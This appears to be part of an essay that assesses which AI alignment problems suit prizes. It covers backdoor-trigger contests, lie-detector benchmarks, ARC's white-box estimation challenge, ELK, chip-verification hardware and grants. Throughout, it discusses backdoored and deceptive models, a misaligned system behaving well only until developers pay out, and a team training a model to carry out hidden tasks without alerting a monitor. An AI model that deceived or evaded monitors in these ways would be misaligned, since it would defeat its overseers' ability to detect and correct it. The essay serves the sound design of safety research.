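Little direct evidence shows whether methods tuned on planted flaws also find faults that arose in ordinary training, because researchers rarely have a complete list of those faults to score against. The available evidence gives reason to doubt that they do. EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is lying. The probes often did very well on the data they came from. The team later tested five of them on its wider collection of datasets, and each did significantly worse than chance on at least one, giving honest replies higher deception scores than lies. Since probes can fail this badly on a different set of deliberately produced lies, they may also fail on lies that a model learned to tell by accident.

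Backdoor probes have a similar problem. In 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when its own backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, but cautioned that this might not hold for models that became deceptive naturally. zxsimon's team tried the method during the Jane Street puzzle and found that harmless, unusual strings scored about as well as real triggers. This was one informal test by people who had not solved the large models, but it suggests that such a probe may partly be detecting unusual input.

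A blind audit at Anthropic came closer to a realistic investigation. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, taught a model about errors in the software that grades AI answers during training, then trained it to exploit them. Four teams looked for the model's objective without knowing what it was. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, and the one that could only talk to the model did not. But the training data included invented documents describing the grading errors, and no such documents would exist for an unintended fault.

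Some methods seem to work on both planted faults and those that arise in training. Anthropic later built AI agents that searched for the same planted objective, and used them to help check Claude Opus 4 before its release. The agents were useful there too, though nobody can say what share of the model's faults they missed. Jessica Rumbelow's team found three of the four MIT trojans by generating images that a network scored as typical of each category. She had earlier worked on similar methods for language models, during which she and Matthew Watkins discovered that odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" made GPT-3 behave bizarrely. Nobody had planted these triggers, which were fragments of internet text that the model had a symbol for but that barely appeared in its training data.

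A method that fails to find a planted flaw may still be useful. A backdoor triggered only by 15 exact digits is far harder to stumble on than a habit of flattering users, which may show up in thousands of ordinary conversations. An organiser could get better evidence by adding a few older models whose natural faults researchers have since documented, and scoring entrants on those separately. However, AI systems trained on that documentation might already contain the answers.

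## Which alignment problems could carry a prize

A prize for finding a planted fault covers one small, well-defined task. At the other extreme, *Proposal for an AI safety prize* describes a prize for the ability to produce a safe artificial general intelligence, as indicated by a system that appears aligned for at least three months. Most problems that alignment researchers study lie between these two, and they vary widely in how well they meet the six conditions for a good prize.

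| Problem | Clear goal, free method | Cheap to check | Hard to fake | Partial credit | Many possible winners | Safe in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a planted trigger | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting known lies | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting behaviour from weights | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
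| Theorems in alignment theory | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware that verifies chip use | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Finding unplanned deception | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Alignment as a whole | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Finding planted triggers, detecting known lies and making predictions from a model's weights are the problems best suited to a prize, because the organiser can know the right answers in advance. A prize is least suited to detecting unplanned deception or solving alignment as a whole, since the right answers may still be unknown after the contest ends.

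### Lies that a judge can't look up

Cadenza Labs and its partners have the best win condition so far for lie detection. They rank detectors by average AUROC on hidden datasets from nine independent teams, so a detector that has learned one team's habits gains little. Entrants can still score well by checking facts instead of detecting lies. When EleutherAI held the judge's own knowledge constant across trivia questions, the judge's ability to spot a false "I don't know" fell to roughly chance.

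An organiser can make fact-checking less useful by choosing lies that general knowledge can't expose. Cadenza Labs' call for datasets listed lies about a model's own past actions, policies and private state alongside lies about the world. For example, a model might falsely say "I ran the tests and they all passed" in a conversation that doesn't show the results. If half the final score came from lies like this, an entry that only checked facts could not win easily. A win would still not show that the entry can detect lies that nobody knows how to label.

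The organiser also has to enforce the rules from the first day. In the first week of the 2026 contest, a rival's black-box entry scored far above EleutherAI's, which led EleutherAI's team to concentrate on black-box methods. The rival had used a stronger judge model than the rules allowed and was disqualified.

### Predicting a network from its weights

An AI system might behave well in every test and still do something catastrophic in a rare situation. Running it on random inputs is a slow way to find out. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the ELK contest, hopes to calculate the risk from the network's weights instead.

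*Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who understands this structure can estimate each chance from about a million runs and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas only counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

The same idea works for a single artificial neuron that doubles its input and outputs zero if the result is negative. If the inputs follow the standard bell curve, a formula gives the average output as 2 ÷ √(2π), or about 0.80. Averaging the neuron's outputs on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.12. Networks with many layers have no simple exact formula, so the aim is to find a good approximation that takes less computation than sampling.

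In June 2026 the Center turned this into a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a randomly generated network and estimates its average output. Each program must stay within a compute limit, and the one with the lowest mean squared error wins. The organiser can obtain nearly exact answers by running each network a vast number of times, but the compute limit prevents entrants from doing the same.

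The first phase mostly rewarded variations of sampling, although the Center wanted analysis of the weights and had expected it to win, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey (jamesrahenry, 2026), describes a team that entered both kinds of method. Its analytical entry scored about 18 times worse than its sampling entry. But the team also used an analysis of the early layers to correct its samples, which cut their error by about 18% in the team's tests.

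AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to help analytical methods. It also tightened the rules on how programs do arithmetic. The Center had warned that entrants could hack the software that counted each program's arithmetic, for example by changing the count in memory. In the second phase, programs may do arithmetic only through that software and get at most 0.4 seconds per network for anything else. At the end of the first phase, the organisers removed two entries from the top of the public leaderboard whose accuracy no published method could explain.

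The two phases carry $150,000 in prizes, and the results of the second were due in November 2026. The Center also gives $30,000 at its own discretion for methods that improve understanding. It is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque AI-written code, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. Offering a judged prize alongside the scored one is a sensible way to reward an idea that loses to a better-engineered version of an old method.

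A win would leave the most important step undone, because real AI systems are trained rather than random. The Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, and the Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on one with 432 parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the model in the Jane Street puzzle, has 671 billion. If the method ever worked on the largest models, the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that it should let developers catch deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share their aims, during training.

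A prize for a small trained network would need a different rule. If the network were fixed and public, an entrant could work out its average output beforehand and submit a program that just printed the number. *Competing with sampling* deals with a similar loophole by asking for the average in many randomly chosen contexts. An organiser could keep the contexts secret until the program ran, so the entrant would need a method that worked for all of them.

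### A trigger-finding contest in full

Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel used the best basic win condition for planted triggers, which was to identify the trigger and the hidden behaviour by any method. But their contest had only three large models, too few to show much about how reliable a method was. A larger contest could test reliability if the organiser got five things right.

A prize for detecting hidden triggers in language models should pay several independent teams to plant them. If one team plants every trigger, entrants may learn only how that team works. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and found that the training method greatly affected how easily an investigator could uncover them. Behaviours taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught by demonstration. Twelve teams could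 each make 20 models with triggers and 20 without. The leaderboard would use two teams' models, and the other ten teams' models would be kept secret for the final.

The clean models should also be trained on the trigger phrases, paired with normal responses, so that a method that only detects unusual phrases raises false alarms. ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, for a $51,200 contest, reports that every public scanner the organisers tried classified their backdoored model as clean, and that several rated a clean model as more suspicious.

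Entrants should have to name the trigger. Each planting team would write a short program to decide which phrases count as correct, and the organiser would test it against the model before the contest. Otherwise, a trigger that fires more widely than intended, like the one in Jane Street's warm-up model, could cause disputes. The organiser should reject random-looking strings that force the right output without resembling the trigger.

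A correct trigger would earn one point and a wrong one would lose one. An entry that named a trigger in all 400 final models and got 150 right would score −100, while one that named only 150 and got 130 right would score 110. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A company scanning thousands of mostly clean models would need a heavier penalty. If one model in 1,000 had a trigger, and a scanner caught 90% of triggers but also flagged 5% of clean models, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

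Each program would run offline on the organiser's machines to keep the final models secret. A limit of two GPU-hours per model would stop a rich team from winning just by using more compute. Teams would get three attempts at the leaderboard and one at the final.

The final needs about 200 models with triggers to distinguish a method that finds 90% from one that finds 80%. The usual formula for comparing two success rates is

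*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally good methods (95% confidence), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). Each method needs to be tested on about 200 models, which can be the same for both. With only 20 models, the better method would tie or lose about a quarter of the time.

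The calculation assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same team won't be. If success on any two models from the same team has a correlation of just 0.05, 200 models from ten teams give the organiser about as much information as 103 independent ones. More teams making fewer models each would therefore be better, if the organiser could find them.

For a grand prize, the organiser could require at least 170 correct triggers out of 200 and no more than four false alarms on the 200 clean models. A method that finds 90% of triggers on average would meet the first requirement about 99% of the time, while one that finds 80% would meet it only about 5% of the time. A method that wrongly flags 1% of clean models on average would usually meet the second requirement, while one that wrongly flags 5% would almost always fail it.

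The table estimates the cost, excluding prize money and staff time. It assumes 100 teams, of which 20 reach the final, and small models that take 20 GPU-hours each to train.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planting teams | 12 teams × $25,000 | $300,000 |
| Training | 480 models × 20 GPU-hours × $2.50 | $24,000 |
| Leaderboard | 300 attempts × 80 models × 2 GPU-hours × $2.50 | $120,000 |
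| Final | 20 entries × 400 models × 2 GPU-hours × $2.50 | $40,000 |
| Total | | $484,000 |

Very large models would cost too much to train in the numbers needed to measure success rates. Based on zxsimon's figure for Jane Street's three models, training 200 like them would cost more than $3 million. An organiser could still add two or three as a separate challenge.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a similar long programme with secret test models and a public leaderboard. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that searching for the trigger itself was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. But methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the researchers still consider large language models an unsolved problem.

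They also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop by themselves when they learn a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An entrant who reported one in a supposedly clean model would lose a point, even though the fault was real. The organiser could let entrants report such faults separately for a small judged prize. A win in the main contest would still show only that a method finds triggers that these ten teams planted before anyone had seen its code. In a second round, the organiser could give the winning code to new teams and pay them to plant triggers that evade it.

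### Latent knowledge and theorems

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a much worse candidate for a large prize. The best available judging rule is still the Alignment Research Center's, under which a proposal wins if the judges need a new counterexample to defeat it. But an entrant can satisfy this rule with a proposal too complicated for the judges to break in the time they have, and surviving their objections doesn't show that the proposal works. The Center has since described its earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its research, and now values the chance to make progress by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics". A funder who still wants work on ELK could pay small sums for new ideas and new counterexamples, as the Center did in 2022.

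Theorems look more promising because software can check the proofs. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on how a large AI foundation should spend its money, suggests formal verification as the most obvious use for a large prize. The winner would prove that a model, probably a new one designed to make the proof possible, has some desirable property.

Choosing which property to ask entrants to prove is difficult. An AI that does nothing will never resist being shut down, so a prize for a proof that an AI accepts shutdown must also require the AI to be useful. The funder then has to define usefulness, and an entrant will look for the easiest system that meets the definition. Even a good theorem about an idealised agent does not show whether any trained network resembles that agent.

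In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks a winner. Researchers have proved that, if both sides argue perfectly, the judge can in theory settle far harder questions than it could alone. But a real AI could give a dishonest argument of 1,000 steps in which neither side can find the error. A funder could offer a prize for rules under which the honest side wins without needing much more computing than its opponent. Entrants could make this easy by assuming that the honest side can always find the error, so the funder would have to specify the permitted assumptions in advance.

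AI systems have become so good at formal problems that a precise statement of an alignment problem might now be scarcer than a proof. A funder could first hold a judged contest for statements, then pay anyone who finds a trivial proof or a system that satisfies a statement but is plainly unsafe. Only the statements that survived would be eligible for a proof prize. Testing them would cost little because AI could make the first attempts to break them.

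### Hardware and advance purchases

OscarD thinks the most promising candidate is hardware to verify how AI chips are used, because funders know it would help and can specify it in detail. OscarD cites the AI Futures Project, which has argued for devices that would make existing data centres "inference-only", able to run finished AI models but not train new ones. Such devices could let rival countries check each other's compliance with an agreement to stop or slow training. The prize could go to a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality.

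One possible device would limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, since training usually needs much more of this traffic than inference. An organiser could test the device by installing it in a small data centre and paying attackers to try to train a model there without being caught. People can carry out an attack on hardware, unlike an ELK counterexample.

A device could pass the test and still fail later. Researchers have developed training methods that need hundreds of times less traffic between chips, and a device built to stop current methods might miss newer ones. Training by trial and error also consists largely of running the model, which makes it harder to distinguish from inference. A win would not show that the device could resist a government with years to attack it, or that governments had declared all their data centres.

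A funder could make an advance market commitment instead of paying for a prototype. This is a promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. For example, the funder could promise $3,000 each for the first 10,000 devices that pass the tests. It would spend nothing if nobody succeeded and $30 million if companies delivered the full order. Several suppliers could share the order, and each would have a reason to make the device cheap to manufacture. The Ansari XPRIZE offered no such incentive, and its winning spacecraft never became a commercial product.

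The best-known purchase commitment promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Its funders knew that those countries needed the vaccines. Data-centre owners, by contrast, have little reason to install a device that restricts what they can do unless a law or treaty requires it, so the funder might buy 10,000 devices that nobody uses. A prize for a prototype therefore makes more sense at first, followed by a purchase commitment once a government has agreed to require the device.

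### Faults that nobody planted

The closest precedent for a prize on deception that arises unplanned is a contest judged by a jury. One such contest, for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, attracted more than 600 entries, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Entrants can game this kind of contest by trying thousands of prompts and submitting the strangest result. If a model says something alarming by chance once in 1,000 replies, 5,000 attempts will produce about five such replies.

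An organiser could instead ask entrants to describe a situation and predict what the model will do in it, then test the prediction with fresh prompts and a comparison model. This would expose most lucky finds. It would not show whether the model meant to deceive anyone, and judges would still have to decide how much the behaviour mattered.

The organiser also can't tell how many faults everyone missed, but could estimate the number the way ecologists estimate fish populations, from the overlap between two samples. If one team finds 20 faults, another independently finds 15, and five appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. The teams have found 30 different faults, so about 30 would remain. But this assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If a model hides its worst fault, both teams will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

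A prize for alignment as a whole has the same weakness on a larger scale. Under the proposed three-month test, a deceptive system would only have to behave well until its developers collected the money. If the system instead failed at random, three months without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one a month, with 95% confidence, which is far too weak a guarantee when the first failure might be a disaster.

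Judges who evaluated the theory behind a system would still have trouble establishing whether it would work. In a discussion of *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, one participant imagined an entrant saying that the judges couldn't prove the proposal would fail, and the judges replying that the entrant couldn't prove it would work. The participant thought a narrower problem such as ELK would help, but that people could still disagree about whether it needed to be solved in advance.

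### Billion-dollar prizes

Several people have proposed very large alignment prizes. Rethink Priorities reports that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy tentatively considered spending about $1 billion on one, though the figure was mainly a placeholder to show how large the prize could get. Rethink Priorities itself put the cost at $10 million to $2 billion. Before it collapsed, the Future Fund suggested narrower targets. One was a complete explanation of an image-recognition network the size of GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Another was a classifier that almost perfectly resists images designed to fool it, without losing any accuracy on ordinary images. A computer could score the classifier, but judges would have to decide what counted as a complete explanation.

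*Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes asking experts to price many possible outcomes, perhaps by dividing play money among the outcomes. Its examples include $1.2 billion for software that automatically traces how a model reaches its answers and $80 million for a one-hour meeting between a safety researcher and the US president. The meeting is easy to verify, but whoever arranged it would earn the $80 million even if nothing came of it.

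The essay also suggests paying for a cheap security measure that independent forecasters think lowers the risk of someone stealing a model's weights. That would give entrants a reason to persuade the forecasters as well as to improve security, much like the Future Fund's prize for changing its own estimates.

The proposal to spend a few million dollars on design first is better. The essay estimates that the planners of the vaccine commitment spent $1 million to $2 million designing a $1.5 billion scheme, or about 0.1% of its value. It contrasts this with an XPRIZE contest in which several teams passed the published tests but failed subjective judging, so nobody won the grand prize.

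OscarD gives a financial argument for paying later. A donor whose investments grow quickly might have more than twice as much to give by the time someone wins, and could use better AI to help judge the entries. This works only if the donor can wait, because a solution that takes five years is worth much less if advanced AI arrives in three.

A single prize would also suit only some researchers. Rethink Priorities paraphrases one person's view that several $10 million contests would probably be better than one $100 million contest, because mathematicians, philosophers and machine-learning engineers would respond to different questions. This seems right, since alignment's questions are still so unsettled. Running ten smaller contests would also let a funder discover a bad rule after spending a tenth of the money.

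### Whether the scorable problems matter

OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to even a narrow part of alignment in enough detail for a technical prize. The Alignment Research Center's estimation contest partly answers this doubt because it has an exact score and comes directly from the Center's main research. But the Center hopes to build up from random networks to real AI systems, and the score can't show whether that plan will work.

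The strongest objection is that problems get prizes because they are easy to score, while the important ones go unfunded. OscarD warns that a prize can draw people away from more valuable work. One commenter on *Pulling on AI safety with money* wrote that many alignment problems have no robust measure of success, and that AI systems may already be able to do research on those that do. If so, a funder could spend the prize money on computing instead of a contest.

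The essay's reply was that AI is good at problems with a continuous score but worst at those with a clear goal and no known method, which are the ones prizes should target. That reply has held up poorly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had a clear goal and no known method. AI may still struggle with hardware, which people have to build and attack in the real world.

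Narrow contests can produce tools for the harder problems. Reese and colleagues say that some of TrojAI's methods can help people find and fix ordinary safety flaws. A lie detector that works only when someone can check the facts could still be used to monitor an AI agent doing routine work. Such tools are useful, but a funder should not describe them as progress towards solving alignment as a whole.

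OscarD also suggests a contest that would be easier to score than most alignment research and closer to practical use. Entrants would use a weak AI model to build a supervisor that flags malicious actions by a stronger model, which the organisers would have deliberately misaligned. The supervisor would need to reach a minimum reliability within a compute limit. It would only have to identify harmful actions, not determine what the stronger model believes.

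If a supervisor catches 95% of malicious actions and its misses are independent, an attack that needs three such actions to go uncaught would succeed only once in 8,000 attempts. But a capable attacker would look for actions that the supervisor always misses, so the organiser should pay a separate team to train the attacking model against each finalist. The result would still depend on whether that team's attacks resembled those of a future AI.

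### Grants for the same work

Grants suit problems that researchers can describe but can't yet score. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which started in 2025 with support from other governments, companies and charities, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. UK AISI can also offer computing and advice from its own researchers, according to its *The Alignment Project*. By comparison, expert panels in the main alignment contests since 2017 have awarded only about $620,000 in total.

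A grant of £450,000 can support a small team for a year or two, whether or not its idea works. For ELK or debate, that guaranteed funding matters more than the size of a possible prize. A mathematician might spend a year discovering that a definition is useless, a helpful result that would win nothing in most contests. Grants also let a funder support many directions at once. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), its call for technical AI safety research, covered 21 research areas, and writing a fair win condition for each would have taken a huge amount of work.

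The main disadvantage of grants is that someone has to choose the researchers. A panel can compare track records and plans, but it may reject an unknown person whose strange method works. A trigger-finding contest would test the method regardless of who invented it. Grant applicants also have to wait for a decision, and grant programmes can close. The Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

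For most of these problems, a funder should use both grants and prizes. Grants could go to the teams that plant triggers, write datasets of lies or attack verification hardware, because the contest depends on their work even if no entrant wins. Prizes could go to the detectors and devices. For ELK, unplanned deception and alignment as a whole, most of the money should go to grants until someone finds a better way to recognise success.

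### Results that should stay private

Some safety problems meet every condition except the last, that entrants can do the work in public. A contest for the hardest backdoor to detect would be easy to score and probably attract many capable people, but its winner would publish instructions for sabotaging AI models. The same applies to contests for stealing model weights, defeating verification hardware, or getting a model to help someone make a biological weapon.

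Defensive contests can create similar material. At a workshop on AI deception, one of the researchers' top-rated ideas for testing lie detectors was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without alerting the other team's monitor (*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*). This would be a much more realistic test than a fixed dataset. But if the first team won, publishing its method would show everyone how to evade the monitor.

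Publishing a good detector also carries some risk, because a developer could train a model against it until the detector stopped working. Cadenza Labs requires entrants to release their code under an open licence, which is reasonable while detectors are experimental, since other researchers can find faults in them. It would be less sensible for a detector that companies relied on to monitor powerful systems.

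If a contest would produce attacks that are dangerous to publish, the organiser can invite only vetted teams, keep the attacks secret and publish just the scores. Companies already pay outsiders to report security flaws privately. But this means fewer entrants, including fewer of the unknown outsiders who make prizes attractive. If only a dozen teams could safely take part, the funder would do better to hire several of them.

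Rethink Priorities warns that a large prize could attract talented people who know little about the risks, and that some might find ways to make AI more capable while looking for ways to make it safer. For example, predicting a network's behaviour from its weights might eventually help engineers train better networks. This is a weak reason to avoid contests on small random networks, but a funder should reconsider the danger before offering $100 million for the same method on the largest models.
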